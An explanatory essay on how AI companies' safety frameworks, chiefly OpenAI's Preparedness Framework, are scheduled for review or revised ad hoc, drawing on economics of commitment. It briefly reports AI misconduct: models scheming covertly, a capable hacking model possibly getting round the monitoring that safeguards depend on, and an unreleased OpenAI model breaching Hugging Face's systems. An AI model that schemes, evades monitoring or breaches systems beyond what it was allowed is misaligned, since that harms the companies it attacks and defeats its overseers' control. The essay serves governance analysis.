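# Scheduled Review and Ad Hoc Revision of AI Developers' Safety Frameworks

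## What safety frameworks are and how their revision can be timed

A safety framework is a document in which a company that builds highly capable AI models sets out how it will test them for severe risks and what safeguards it will adopt if the tests find something dangerous. Companies began to publish these documents voluntarily in 2023. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI calls its the Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind calls its the Frontier Safety Framework. Twelve companies had one by December 2025, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, the nonprofit that introduced the idea of such frameworks.

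All twelve companies address in their frameworks how the text will change over time. Some promise to review the framework every year, while others say only that they will update it as they learn. The choice affects how soon a company corrects a rule that experience has shown to be wrong, and how easily it can drop a rule that has become a nuisance.

### What a framework contains

Pistillo (2025), in *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, breaks a safety framework into two steps. The company first states the conditions under which it would be too dangerous to continue developing or releasing a model without further protection. It then commits to add that protection once a model meets the conditions, or to stop if the protection falls short. The conditions are usually levels of ability, which serve as a proxy for risk because nobody can measure the risk directly. A capability threshold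 is a level of dangerous ability at which a framework calls for stronger safeguards.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), for example, covers three risk areas: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that speeds up AI research. It sets two thresholds in each area, High and Critical. A model reaches High in biology if it can meaningfully help people with only basic training make a known biological or chemical threat. OpenAI must then have strong security around the model, and safeguards against misuse before anyone outside the company can use it. A model reaches Critical if it could help an expert develop a highly dangerous new pathogen. OpenAI commits to halting further development at that point until it has specified adequate safeguards. A group of senior staff called the Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, OpenAI's leadership accepts or rejects them, and a committee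 of the board oversees their decisions.

Not every framework has all of these parts. METR found safeguards for released models in all twelve frameworks, capability thresholds in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. A company may also keep more than one document, and a promise to review one does not automatically cover the others. For example, OpenAI (2026) published a separate Frontier Governance Framework in May 2026 to match new legal requirements, and kept the Preparedness Framework as the foundation.

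### The first frameworks and the Seoul commitments

Anthropic (2023) published the first framework on 19 September 2023. It borrowed the idea of graded levels, each with stricter precautions than the last, from the US biosafety rules for handling dangerous biological materials. Those rules are fairly stable, but Anthropic warned that its own would almost certainly need "rapid iteration and course correction". It had not yet written the safeguards for the fourth level and promised to write them before any model reached the third.

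OpenAI (2023) followed on 18 December with a version labelled "Beta". It called the text a "living document" and its estimates of the thresholds "speculative". Google DeepMind published its framework on 17 May 2024. In *Introducing the Frontier Safety Framework*, Dragan, King and Dafoe (2024) described it as exploratory and said that the company would review it "periodically". All three companies therefore expected from the start to revise their frameworks.

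Four days later, at a summit in Seoul, sixteen organisations agreed to do something similar. They included the three companies above (Google signing for Google DeepMind) along with Amazon, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral AI, xAI and Zhipu.ai. The UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) committed each signatory to publish a safety framework by the next summit, which France held in February 2025. Each signatory would set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable unless mitigated, and explain how it meant to keep risks below them. If no mitigation could do so, it would not develop or release the model. This was new work for most signatories. *New voluntary commitments (AI Seoul Summit)*, a commentary written at the time, judged that only Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had thresholds of any kind.

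The Seoul text contains little about revision. The signatories said that their approaches "may evolve in the future" and promised to explain any changes publicly. They also promised to keep "continuously reviewing" their internal governance, but they did not commit to considering at any particular time whether a change was needed.

Four more companies joined later, bringing the total to twenty. METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which is undated, lists twelve of them as having a published framework and six as having none. The remaining two, IBM and Samsung, had published documents of a different kind.

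### Review and revision

A review examines whether the framework is still adequate and whether the company has followed it, while a revision changes the text. Companies conflate the two. In the version that METR compared, Google DeepMind wrote that its framework "will be updated at least once a year", and then described an assessment after which it "may" make updates. Read strictly, the company promised first a revision and then a review. OpenAI's wording, "review and potentially update", is clearer.

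A company can review its safety framework without revising it, or revise it without a review. An annual review may conclude that the rules are working and change nothing. That is a legitimate outcome, but if the company publishes nothing about it, outsiders cannot tell whether the review took place. A company can also quickly rewrite a threshold without examining how the old one performed. How often a framework's text changes is therefore weak evidence of whether the company reviews it.

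A developer can also schedule checks on whether it follows its framework without scheduling reviews of the framework itself, so it could pass every check even if its rules were badly out of date. In the version of its policy that METR compared, Anthropic promised to commission an outside check roughly once a year on whether it had kept its main procedural commitments. It said that this check would not cover substantive outcomes, and it gave no interval for re-examining the policy.

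A revision can also loosen a framework, requiring less of the developer, or tighten it, requiring more. Many revisions do some of each. When OpenAI rewrote its framework in 2025, it split up an older risk category, "model autonomy". It gave AI self-improvement its own thresholds and safeguards, and it moved two other abilities, replicating without human help and carrying out long tasks alone, to a research list with lighter duties. Whether this loosened the framework overall depends on which danger one worries about more.

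A changelog is the company's own list of what it changed between versions, and the company can leave changes out or describe them favorably. A redline is a copy that marks every altered word, so readers can judge the changes for themselves.

### Three ways to time it

A fixed-cycle review is due by a set date or at a set interval, whatever has happened in the meantime. A hypothetical clause might read: "The company will complete a review of this framework by 30 June each year." Anyone can tell whether such a review is late, provided the company announces when it has finished.

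An event-triggered review falls due when an event named in advance occurs, as in "The company will review this framework within thirty days of a serious safety incident, or of finding that a model has crossed a capability threshold." The effect of such a clause depends heavily on how plainly it describes the event. A break-in at another company's network is hard to deny, but Google DeepMind itself decides whether its trigger has been met. That trigger is reasonable grounds to believe that the framework's adequacy, or the company's adherence to it, has been materially undermined.

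Ad hoc revision can happen without a scheduled date or a triggering event, as in "The chief executive may amend this framework at any time, with the board's approval." The phrase "living document" also falls into this category. OpenAI uses it, as does Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists nine dated versions. The phrase implies that the framework will change but doesn't oblige the company to check whether changes are needed.

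Most companies that set an interval for updates combine it with another provision. Five of the twelve update clauses that METR quotes set an interval. It is a year at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Amazon and the Emirati company G42, and six months at Microsoft, which promises to hold "an explicit discussion" of possible improvements. Amazon also promises updates for significant technological developments, and G42 must write a more advanced threshold once a model reaches an existing one. The other seven clauses set no interval, though some of those companies promise updates in general terms. METR's illustrative draft, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), provides for assessments "at least annually or upon material changes".

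A company may also revise its framework in response to events when no clause requires it to. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported in August 2026 that OpenAI was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons. An unreleased OpenAI model had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and there was early evidence that another, Astra, might meet the Critical threshold for cyberattacks. Such a rewrite follows from an event-triggered review only if the company had committed beforehand to act on such events. Otherwise, the leadership was free not to respond.

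### Questions to ask of a review clause

A promise to review a safety framework can be very useful or nearly useless, depending on details that companies often leave out. Six questions identify most of these details.

- How often must the review happen? "Periodically" and "regularly" give no date, so a company that uses them can never be late. Even "every year" leaves open whether the year runs from the last review, the last revision or the release of a model.
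- What else triggers a review, and who decides that the trigger has gone off?
- Who conducts it? G42 promised an external review. Most of the other companies keep the job in-house, where the people judging whether a rule is still sensible may be the same people whose launch it would delay. Who approves a revision is a separate matter; at Anthropic it is the board.
- Does the company publish the result, including a finding that nothing needs to change? The Seoul signatories promised reasons for changes. They promised nothing about reviews that end without one.
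- May the company change the text between reviews? None of the twelve clauses that METR quotes forbids it.
- What follows if the company misses the date? None of the twelve names a consequence. Where a review is a legal duty, a regulator or a court may supply one.

### Minimum frequencies and revision windows

A company that promises to review its safety framework at least once a year has accepted a minimum-frequency clause. It may not go longer than a year without a review, but it may revise the framework as often as it likes. A revision window, by contrast, is a rule that the company may make certain changes only at scheduled times.

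Suppose a company finishes its yearly review in January. In March it finds that a model planned for release in April has crossed a capability threshold, and that the safeguards its framework requires will take until autumn to build. Under the minimum-frequency clause, the company can raise the threshold in March and release the model in April without breaking its commitment. If it may raise thresholds only in January, it has to delay the release or openly break its own rule.

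Revision windows can delay urgent corrections. Suppose the company instead learns in March that its threshold is too high, and that weaker models than it had assumed are already dangerous. A window that covers every change would leave the bad threshold in place until January. The natural fix is to restrict only loosening to the window and allow tightening at any time, but then somebody has to decide whether mixed changes, like OpenAI's reshuffle of model autonomy, count as loosening. In a voluntary framework, the company can also delete the window it wrote, unless the rule covers changes to itself.

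No company in METR's comparison limited revisions to a set window, though a few had weaker constraints. Anthropic committed to publishing a new version before its changes took effect, which gives outsiders notice but no power to block them. Magic, a small developer of coding models, said it might raise its threshold over time, but required its board's approval and input from outside advisers before doing so. Rules like these can slow the loosening of a framework, but they don't prevent a company from loosening it the week before a launch.

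### Two dangers

A framework's rules can stay unchanged after experience has shown them to be mistaken. In an early case that Pistillo describes, GPT-4 was the latest publicly available model when OpenAI published its framework in December 2023. Within about a year, OpenAI had released o1 and announced o3, which were considerably more capable. Testers were also reporting a dangerous ability that the framework did not cover, called scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own aims. Pistillo also relays a complaint that the frameworks of that period had no clear mechanism for regular updates. An outdated framework can also keep a company spending effort on a safeguard that has turned out to protect nobody.

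The opposite failure is to loosen a rule because it has started to constrain the developer. *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, an essay by someone who worked with METR on the original idea, gives as its first goal creating "forcing functions", meaning pressures that would make developers work urgently on reducing risk. A company that has declared it unsafe to train a model of a certain ability without certain protections has a strong reason to build those protections in time. That reason disappears if everyone at the company expects the declaration to change as the deadline approaches.

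Outsiders can find it very hard to tell whether a company loosened a rule for convenience or because it learned something. A company acting for convenience will normally say that it has learned something, and sometimes it will have. In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its promise to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level regardless of what its competitors did. GovAI, a research group that studies AI governance, concluded in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that being honest about constraints was better than keeping commitments the company would not follow in practice. GovAI was also concerned that other developers would use the update as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

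## The case for a fixed cycle and the case for revising at will

A fixed review date gives somebody a deadline. Without one, some companies may not get round to re-examining their safety frameworks, because the people who would do it are usually busy testing and releasing the next model. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, gathered the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and found more than one labelled version for only seven. Some of the other five developers may have reviewed their frameworks and found nothing to fix, which would produce no new version.

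A fixed review date also helps outsiders. They can ask on that day whether the review has happened, and they can send criticism before the company settles the text. If a revision is unannounced, they can comment only once the new rule is in force.

A fixed date can also separate the decision to revise from any particular launch, so the people deciding whether a threshold is too strict are less likely to be deciding in the same week whether to ship a product. This helps less when a company releases models more often. A company with one large release a year can hold its review six months away from it. If a company releases a model every two months, a date picked at random falls on average one month before the next launch.

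### Irregular lessons

The main argument for revising at will is that developers can't predict when they will learn something that calls for a change. A test may reveal an ability that nobody had listed, or a safeguard may fail in use. A breach and test results that nobody could have scheduled led OpenAI to start rewriting its framework in August 2026. GovAI had misgivings about what Anthropic dropped from its policy that February, but approved of the company's willingness to keep rewriting it. GovAI expects today's frameworks to go out of date as models improve, and doesn't want the industry to settle early on one approach.

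A scheduled review can also become a formality. A committee that must report every June will do so whether or not it has learned anything, and the easiest report to write is that the framework remains adequate. The schedule may also slow corrections, because managers can tell an employee who raises a problem in August to wait until June. The Federation of American Scientists' *Scaling AI Safely* describes a similar failure with precise thresholds, in which developers tick off outdated criteria instead of judging whether a model is dangerous.

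However, a company that can revise its framework whenever it likes can also leave it unchanged indefinitely or loosen a rule the week before a launch. Zhu's figures give some reason to worry about how companies use that freedom. About three quarters of the 306 changes to existing commitments weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. The share falls to just under half when the total includes the 173 commitments that companies added.

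These figures don't show motives, and Zhu does not infer any. The early frameworks were partly guesswork, and a company whose first guess was too strict would have good reason to loosen its framework. The coding also depends on the judgement of one researcher working with language models. The sample combines companies that promised annual reviews with companies that did not, so it cannot show which approach leads to more loosening.

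### The cost of waiting for the review

Suppose a company changes its framework only at a review every 12 months, and is equally likely to discover a faulty rule at any point in the cycle. It will wait six months on average to fix the rule, and almost a year if it discovers the fault just after a review. If it releases a model every two months, about three models will ship under a rule it knows to be faulty, and six in the worst case. More generally, with a review every *T* months and a release every *r* months, the average number is *T*/(2*r*), so halving the time between reviews halves the number of models affected.

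The difference between the two patterns is somewhat smaller in practice, because a company that revises at will also needs time to draft and approve a change. If the rule is too strict, the delay means that three models carry unnecessary safeguards, but if it is too lax, three models reach the public without safeguards they need, and the company may be unable to undo the result.

Lessons probably don't arrive evenly either. Many come from testing and releasing a new model, so a company that reviews its framework just before its largest release of the year will wait longest to apply the most useful ones.

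All of this holds only if the company cannot or will not act between reviews. Under a minimum-frequency clause, it can fix the rule the next day. The drawbacks of delay therefore apply to companies with revision windows and to companies that habitually save problems for the review.

### Time inconsistency

The argument for binding a company in advance comes from economics. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where it would be best if nobody built houses. The government announces that it will not build dams or levees there. If people believed this, they would stay away. But once houses are there, protecting them becomes the best policy. People foresee this, so they build, and the government ends up paying for the levees.

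Economists call this problem time inconsistency. A plan that was best when the government announced it is no longer best when the time comes to carry it out, even though nothing unexpected has happened and the government's aims have not changed.

Kydland and Prescott use a model with two periods to show where the loss comes from. The policymaker chooses a policy π₁ now and π₂ later. The public makes a decision x₁ now and x₂ later, and S measures how well things turn out for society. Because people look ahead, x₁ depends on the π₂ they expect. By the second period x₁ is in the past, so a policymaker who decides afresh chooses the π₂ for which

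∂S/∂π₂ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂π₂) = 0.

A policymaker who could settle both policies at the start would add another term to the left-hand side before setting it to zero:

(∂x₁/∂π₂) · [∂S/∂x₁ + (∂S/∂x₂)(∂x₂/∂x₁)].

This term measures how the later policy affects what people do beforehand. A policymaker who decides again later leaves the term out because it is too late to influence x₁.

For a safety framework, x₁ is the work that staff put into safeguards before a model reaches a threshold, and π₂ is the company's decision to enforce the threshold or waive it. Suppose the model is finished but the security the threshold requires is not. The threshold can no longer motivate the earlier work, and its most visible effect is to delay the product. Even directors who care deeply about safety might decide that one waiver will do little harm. If staff expect that decision, they have less reason to start early.

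Kydland and Prescott stress that policymakers don't have to be "stupid or evil" for this to happen. They recommend rules simple enough that anyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and procedures that make the rules slow to change except in emergencies. They suggest, for example, that Congress legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. A company releasing a model every two months would release about twelve in that time, so a safety framework would need a much shorter delay.

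### Escape clauses

A rule that nobody can set aside will sometimes do serious damage. In 1992 the economist Susanne Lohmann proposed allowing departures but attaching a penalty to them. In Lohmann's model, a government appoints a central banker who dislikes inflation more than the government does. This keeps inflation low, but the banker responds too weakly to shocks such as a slump. The government therefore keeps the power to dismiss the banker, but incurs a penalty if it does so. The penalty is large enough to deter dismissal in ordinary times but not in an extreme slump, so the banker, knowing this, gives way to the government when such a slump occurs.

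It is hard to set the right penalty for breaking a rule. If the penalty is too light, the government will override the rule whenever that is convenient, but if it is too heavy, policymakers may avoid making firm promises at all. Cukierman, Kiguel and Liviatan (1992), in *How Much to Commit to an Exchange Rate Rule*, identify the penalty for going back on a commitment as a key reason why policymakers hold back from strong commitments. A company that expects a public scandal every time it loosens a rule may likewise write weaker rules from the start.

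METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023), an early proposal for safety frameworks, also included an escape clause. A company could continue past its limits if it believed that its competitors' progress posed an unacceptable risk and it had tried every other remedy, including pressing hard for regulation. It would have to tell its employees, its board and state authorities that it was using the clause and that its own development was no longer safe.

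Anthropic's first policy contained an escape clause for an "extreme emergency", such as a rogue state developing AI so recklessly that it threatened an imminent catastrophe. The Federation of American Scientists objected that the clause might undermine Anthropic's other commitments if the company could invoke it whenever it judged another developer to be reckless. According to GovAI, the second version broadened this clause by letting Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass one of the policy's thresholds without equivalent protection. GovAI points out that a company using such a clause has an incentive to argue that its own model adds little extra risk, even when that isn't true.

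A strict rule that a company can't change can also distort judgement. Anthropic argued in 2026 that its old policy had given it a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because the declaration would have triggered very expensive safeguards or a pause. Under such a rule, the commercial pressure shifts to the people who interpret the test results. A limit on revisions therefore works poorly unless someone also checks how the company applies its framework.

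### Where the analogy fails

Kydland and Prescott assume that the policymaker pursues a goal society has agreed on. A company also wants revenue and a lead over its competitors, so it would be tempted to loosen an inconvenient threshold even without time inconsistency.

A company also lacks an outside authority to bind it. In the economists' examples, Congress can bind an agency, but at an AI company, the board that approves a threshold can usually approve its removal. The consequences are whatever the company's staff, customers and critics impose afterwards, and nobody has set them in advance.

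Anyone can see a slump in published statistics, but the first evidence that a model has crossed a capability threshold usually comes from the company's own tests. The public therefore can't easily tell whether a claimed emergency is real or just convenient for the company.

Schaumburg and Tambalotti's *An Investigation of the Gains from Commitment in Monetary Policy* (2003) models a middle ground between firm promises and none, in which the policymaker makes the best possible plan and then abandons it with a constant probability that the public knows. A constant probability doesn't describe an AI company's promises well, because the company is most likely to abandon a rule when the rule is about to block something it wants. If the company has kept a threshold for two years while no model came near it, outsiders have learned little about what the company will do when one does.

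The largest difference is that AI companies are still learning what the right rules are. Kydland and Prescott set uncertainty aside, noting that a rule can specify different actions for different observed conditions. Nobody can yet write such a rule for the abilities of future AI models. Kydland and Prescott thought that governments should keep to simple policies, such as constant tax rates, until a tested theory of the economy existed. That advice is sensible when the simple policy is reasonably safe, but it would be bad advice for a company whose threshold was set so high that dangerous models fell below it.

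### A launch two months away

Suppose that a company may loosen its framework only at an annual review, and that it discovers two months before a launch that the model does not meet the current rule. If the timing of the review has nothing to do with the launch, the review is equally likely to fall at any point in the next 12 months, so the chance that it falls before the launch is one in six. Otherwise the company has to meet the rule, hold the model back or openly break its promise. Holding the model until the review would delay it by about four months on average, counting the cases with no delay.

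The company can defeat this protection because it knows when the review will be. Suppose the review is on 1 June and a model that breaks the rule would be ready in April. The company can release a different model in April, loosen the rule on 1 June and launch the delayed model two weeks later. If it releases a model every two months, it will always have a launch within two months after the review, and only needs to choose which model to release then. It could also use the June review to loosen every rule it expects to be inconvenient over the following year. An annual window therefore protects fairly well against loosening in response to a surprise, but only weakly against planned loosening.

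A notice period closes part of the gap. If a loosened rule takes effect three months after the company publishes it, a launch two months away cannot benefit, whatever the date of the review. The chance that the launch benefits falls from one in six to zero. The company can still postpone the launch until the rule takes effect, but critics then have three months to read its reasons and object.

If a clause sets only a minimum frequency for reviews, the company can always hold one next week. That hurried review may count as the year's review, in which case the next one wouldn't be due for another twelve months.

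### Published proposals for updating frameworks

Several authors have advised companies on how to update their frameworks, usually in general terms. The Federation of American Scientists lists a mechanism for regular updates among its nine criteria for a good framework but doesn't propose an interval. METR asked companies to ensure that changes aren't rushed or opaque and that third parties have a chance to criticise the policy.

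Pistillo would tie updates to the development of each model. The company would write a safety case at least before developing a model further, before using it internally and before releasing it. A safety case is a structured argument, based on evidence, that a system is unlikely to cause a catastrophe in a particular setting. If the argument was unconvincing, the company would strengthen the safeguards in its framework. At six new models a year, this could mean 18 checks, far more than an annual review provides.

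However, these checks would take place close to the decisions that create commercial pressure. That matters less when the outcome is a stronger safeguard, which is the case Pistillo describes, but a company would need a separate rule for loosening safeguards. Pistillo also concedes that current safety cases are best guesses and provide much less confidence than those in aviation or nuclear power.

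Pistillo also proposes that standards bodies list the simpler abilities a model needs before it can do something dangerous, and that frameworks refer to this list. That would keep a company from quietly redefining the warning signs. An international standard typically takes about three years to write, so Pistillo suggests that companies start with a preliminary list agreed through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group.

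Zhu proposes that developers list every material change to a commitment and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment, in a form readers can check against the text. Among changes for which the company published some account, readers could not learn from that account what had happened to the commitment in 70% of weakenings and 52% of strengthenings. If merely mentioning the general area counts as disclosure, those figures fall to 33% and 30%. Companies often named the part of the framework they had changed without making clear that they had loosened it. A redline alone would leave readers to work out which changes matter and whether each one strengthens or weakens a commitment.

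### Tightening at any time, loosening on a schedule

None of these four proposals sets different timetables for tightening and loosening. A company could combine their useful parts with a revision window in a clause like this: "The company may tighten this framework at any time. It may loosen the framework only on 1 June, and only if it has published the change, with reasons, by 1 March. Any change to this clause counts as loosening."

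Under this rule, a company that discovers its threshold is too high can lower it the same day, so it no longer waits an average of six months to correct the most dangerous mistakes. A company that wants to loosen a rule for a launch two months away cannot do so, and one that plans further ahead must publish its reasons early.

In Zhu's data, 54 of the 306 changes to existing commitments were mixed, strengthening a commitment in some ways and weakening it in others. Zhu counted all of them as weakening, and a company could do the same. It could often split a mixed change, tightening one part immediately and leaving the weakening until June. Some changes are harder to split. If the company wants to replace human reviewers with automated monitoring, it may have to run both until the window opens. The rule would also have to cover commitments that the company moves into another document, of which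 Zhu found eight.

A good case for loosening would have to wait as well. If lessons arrive evenly through the year, the average wait is six months for the 1 March deadline and three more for the change to take effect, or nine months in all. In that time, a company that releases a model every two months would ship four or five with a safeguard it knows to be useless. Staff would spend time maintaining the safeguard, and it might block legitimate users such as biologists. Opening the window every three months, with the same notice period, would cut the average wait to four and a half months. A change proposed two months before a launch would still take effect too late for that launch. Most of the protection against last-minute loosening comes from the notice period, so frequent windows with a firm notice period look better than a single annual one.

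Another drawback is that companies may hesitate to tighten their frameworks. If a precaution takes one day to adopt and nine months to remove, managers who are only fairly sure they need it may leave it out. A company could reduce this hesitation by giving a safeguard a six-month expiry date and letting it lapse unless someone makes the case for keeping it. The expiry date would be part of the original text, so the lapse would not count as loosening. But overusing temporary safeguards would let companies get round the window.

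The clause also doesn't stop a company from leaving the text unchanged and interpreting its test results generously, and a board can still repeal the clause in breach of its own terms. The advocacy group ARI argues that each of the three leading developers has walked back or worked around its safety commitments over the past two years, and that no external standard prevented this. A voluntary window would make such a retreat slower and easier to notice, but preventing it would require someone outside the company with the power to refuse the change.

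## OpenAI: an annual review promise and a rewrite forced by events

OpenAI has published two versions of its Preparedness Framework, the beta on 18 December 2023 and version 2 on 15 April 2025, almost 16 months later. On 18 August 2026, 16 months after version 2, it announced that it was working on a further change. OpenAI first promised an annual review in version 2, so the promise applies only to the second interval.

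### From a monthly report to a yearly duty

In version 2, OpenAI promises to "review and potentially update" the framework "for continued sufficiency at least once a year". "Sufficiency" here means that the framework is still adequate for the models OpenAI is building. The clause does not specify who must take part, what evidence they must consider or whether OpenAI will tell anyone that the review took place.

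The Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations on proposed changes to the framework, and the chief executive or a delegate decides, as with model releases. Whoever decides whether to release a model therefore also decides whether to loosen a rule that is blocking it. The group's members serve one-year terms at the leadership's discretion, and the leadership can act without them. The board can reverse a decision.

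OpenAI made vaguer promises about parts of the framework. It said it would update its list of tracked risk areas "periodically or when we learn significant new information", and periodically re-examine a list of less understood dangers to see whether any warrants a change to the framework. Neither promise has a date, and OpenAI decides what counts as significant.

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) sets no interval for reviewing the framework as a whole. The only yearly events it includes are a rotation of the Safety Advisory Group's members and a recommended emergency drill. However, a dedicated Preparedness team would send a monthly report on risks to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. If that team or any other thought the framework needed changing, the report would include the proposed wording and the evidence for and against it. The leadership could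 make the reports less frequent.

On paper, the monthly report gave staff twelve chances a year to propose a correction, but nobody was required to consider whether one was needed. Version 2 requires that check once a year and drops the monthly report. It also no longer mentions the Preparedness team, so no named team is responsible for drafting changes. A monthly report with evidence on both sides is probably better for a company that wants to learn quickly, though outsiders would have gained little from it because the reports were internal.

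There is no sign of a version between the beta and version 2. OpenAI (2025) still linked to the beta in a statement for the Paris summit in February 2025, two months before version 2 came out. A small unannounced edit to either text would be much harder to spot.

### What OpenAI changed in April 2025

Version 2 includes a change log of twelve items and gives reasons for most of them. The table compares the two texts directly. It covers the changes that most affect what OpenAI must do and omits the reorganization of model autonomy.

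| Subject | Beta, December 2023 | Version 2, April 2025 | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | Tracked risk with four levels | Outside the framework | Loosening |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked risk | Research list | Loosening |
| Tests during training | At least at every doubling of effective computing power | At a chosen checkpoint, if forecasts suggest severe risk | Loosening |
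| Tests on versions fine-tuned for misuse | Standard practice | Depends on the access outsiders will have | Loosening |
| Outside checks of test results | Independent audits at intervals set by the Safety Advisory Group | When OpenAI thinks a release warrants them and testers are available | Loosening |
| Emergency drills | Recommended at least yearly | No commitment | Loosening |
| A rival's release without comparable safeguards | No provision | OpenAI may adjust its own safeguards, on conditions | Loosening |
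| Safeguards Reports | None | Basis for judging whether protections suffice | Tightening |
| Protection against a misbehaving model, cyber risk | At Critical | From High, for large-scale internal use | Tightening |
| Critical threshold for cyberattacks | Unknown flaws in "all software projects" | Unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" | Tightening |
| Review of the framework | No interval | At least once a year | Tightening |
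| Low and Medium levels | Defined for every risk | Dropped | Neither, by itself |

The number of rows in each direction does not measure how much safer or riskier OpenAI became, because the definition of a threshold that can stop a model's development matters more than a yearly drill.

OpenAI's decision to stop tracking persuasion drew the most public criticism. Under the beta, OpenAI could not release a model with the persuasive power of a leader able to sway a whole country unless safeguards brought the risk down to Medium. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) now requires a tracked risk to be plausible, measurable, severe, new, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria and that it would instead restrict political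 campaigning with its products and investigate misuse. Oren Etzioni, a former head of the Allen Institute for AI, thought this was a mistake at a time when language models were becoming more persuasive. OpenAI's reasoning was coherent, since the harm from manipulation tends to be gradual and hard to attribute to one model. But the change still loosened the framework, because the beta could have prevented a model's release, and investigations of misuse begin only afterward.

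OpenAI dropped the Low and Medium levels because they had played no part in running the framework, although the beta's central rule was that only a model at Medium or below after safeguards could be released to the public. To find that level, OpenAI would rerun its capability tests on the model with its safeguards in place. Version 2 describes this method as flawed. A model that refuses every test question gets a low score, even though a user who finds a way round the refusals can still get the dangerous answer. OpenAI now asks whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and it collects the evidence in a Safeguards Report. The report must list the ways harm could occur, the protection against each, how well that protection works and what risk remains. This is a better way to examine safeguards, but the Safety Advisory Group and the leadership now judge whether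 they are sufficient, instead of applying a level with a written definition.

The clause on rivals lets OpenAI lower its requirements if another developer releases a model with High or Critical abilities and no comparable safeguards. OpenAI reasons that such a release raises the danger for everyone, so its own safeguards achieve less. Before adjusting them, it must rigorously confirm that this has happened, assess that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and acknowledge the change publicly. It must also remain more protective than the rival, which is easy if the rival has almost no safeguards. GovAI warned that a company wanting to use a similar clause in Anthropic's policy has an incentive to find that its own model adds little risk, and the same concern applies here. The clause also lets OpenAI weaken a safeguard without revising the framework, so no review would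 need to come first.

Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, objected that the change log did not mention a reduced commitment. In the beta, OpenAI committed to testing versions of a model that it had fine-tuned (trained further) for a particular kind of misuse. Version 2 tailors such testing to the access that outsiders will have, and gives the release of a model's weights as an example of when to fine-tune. The relevant log entry describes "more detail" on how OpenAI brings out a model's abilities, which would not alert a reader to the reduction. Zhu found the same pattern across the industry. OpenAI could fairly have argued in the log that a user who cannot fine-tune a model poses less of a threat, and that version 2 still calls for tests on a variant that hardly ever refuses.

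OpenAI also changed the thresholds, raising the bar in biology and AI research and lowering it in cybersecurity. In biology, the beta rated a model High if it enabled an expert to develop a new kind of threat, even a weak one. Version 2 counts an expert's new threat only at Critical, and only if it is highly dangerous. For AI research, the beta's example of a Critical ability was a model that could find and confirm a doubling of computing efficiency by itself. Version 2 requires a superhuman research agent, or progress at five times the 2024 pace, sustained for several months. In cybersecurity, a model can now be Critical without being able to break into every piece of software.

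### A disputed sentence in February 2026

In February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model and the first model it treated as High in cybersecurity. At that level, Version 2 requires strong security around the model, safeguards against misuse before outsiders get access, and safeguards against misalignment (the model itself acting against its developer's intentions) before large-scale use inside the company. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI went ahead without the misalignment safeguards and so broke a California law that holds developers to their published frameworks.

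OpenAI denied breaking the law and called its wording ambiguous. It said it had intended the misalignment safeguards only for models that combine High cyber ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction. It judged from indirect tests that GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this autonomy.

Version 2 offers some support for each reading. The requirement appears without conditions in a table column headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines". In the next column, OpenAI explains that "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, a model good at hacking could get round the monitoring on which all the other safeguards depend. The Midas Project's reading is the more natural one, because people look for requirements in the column that lists them. But OpenAI's reading does match the purpose of the rule, since a model that cannot act for long without direction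 is much less able to defeat the company's controls. However, OpenAI puts long-range autonomy on its research list, which is for abilities it cannot yet measure rigorously, so under its reading a binding safeguard would depend on a test that does not properly exist.

An edit of half a dozen words would have settled the matter either way, and the minimum-frequency clause allowed OpenAI to make it the same week. OpenAI appears to have left the sentence alone, possibly because both edits would have been embarrassing. Adding the condition would have looked like loosening a rule to fit a product already on sale, while confirming that there was no condition would have come close to admitting a breach. A review date can help the company in this situation. In April, OpenAI could have corrected the sentence as part of a routine review, without having to present the correction as a response to an accusation.

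### April 2026

If the year is counted from the publication of version 2, the first annual review was due by 15 April 2026. OpenAI does not appear to have announced one. In June 2026, its web page introducing version 2 carried no notice of a later review, and the company did not mention one when it wrote about the framework at length that August.

People outside OpenAI can't tell from the public record whether the company held the review on time and decided to change nothing, started a review and found problems that it was still working on in the summer, or forgot the review. Version 2 permits the first, arguably permits the second, and forbids the third.

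The silence is weak evidence against a review. Suppose an outsider begins 80% confident that OpenAI held one, and thinks that half of all such reviews would lead to a published change. The chance of a review with no change is then 40%, and the chance of no review is 20%. Once April has passed without a new text, the outsider's confidence should fall from 80% to 40/(40 + 20), or about 67%. It should fall further if the outsider thinks a real review is more likely than that to produce changes. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute is a reason to think so, because anyone reviewing the framework that spring would have known of at least one fault in it.

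However, when OpenAI published its Frontier Governance Framework on 28 May 2026, it reused the High and Critical cyber thresholds from version 2 almost word for word. Somebody at the company had presumably reread them and found them good enough to use again. It is unknown whether OpenAI regarded that work as the annual review of the Preparedness Framework. A dated two-line note naming the reviewers and stating their conclusion would have removed the doubt with little effort.

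### Astra and the Critical threshold

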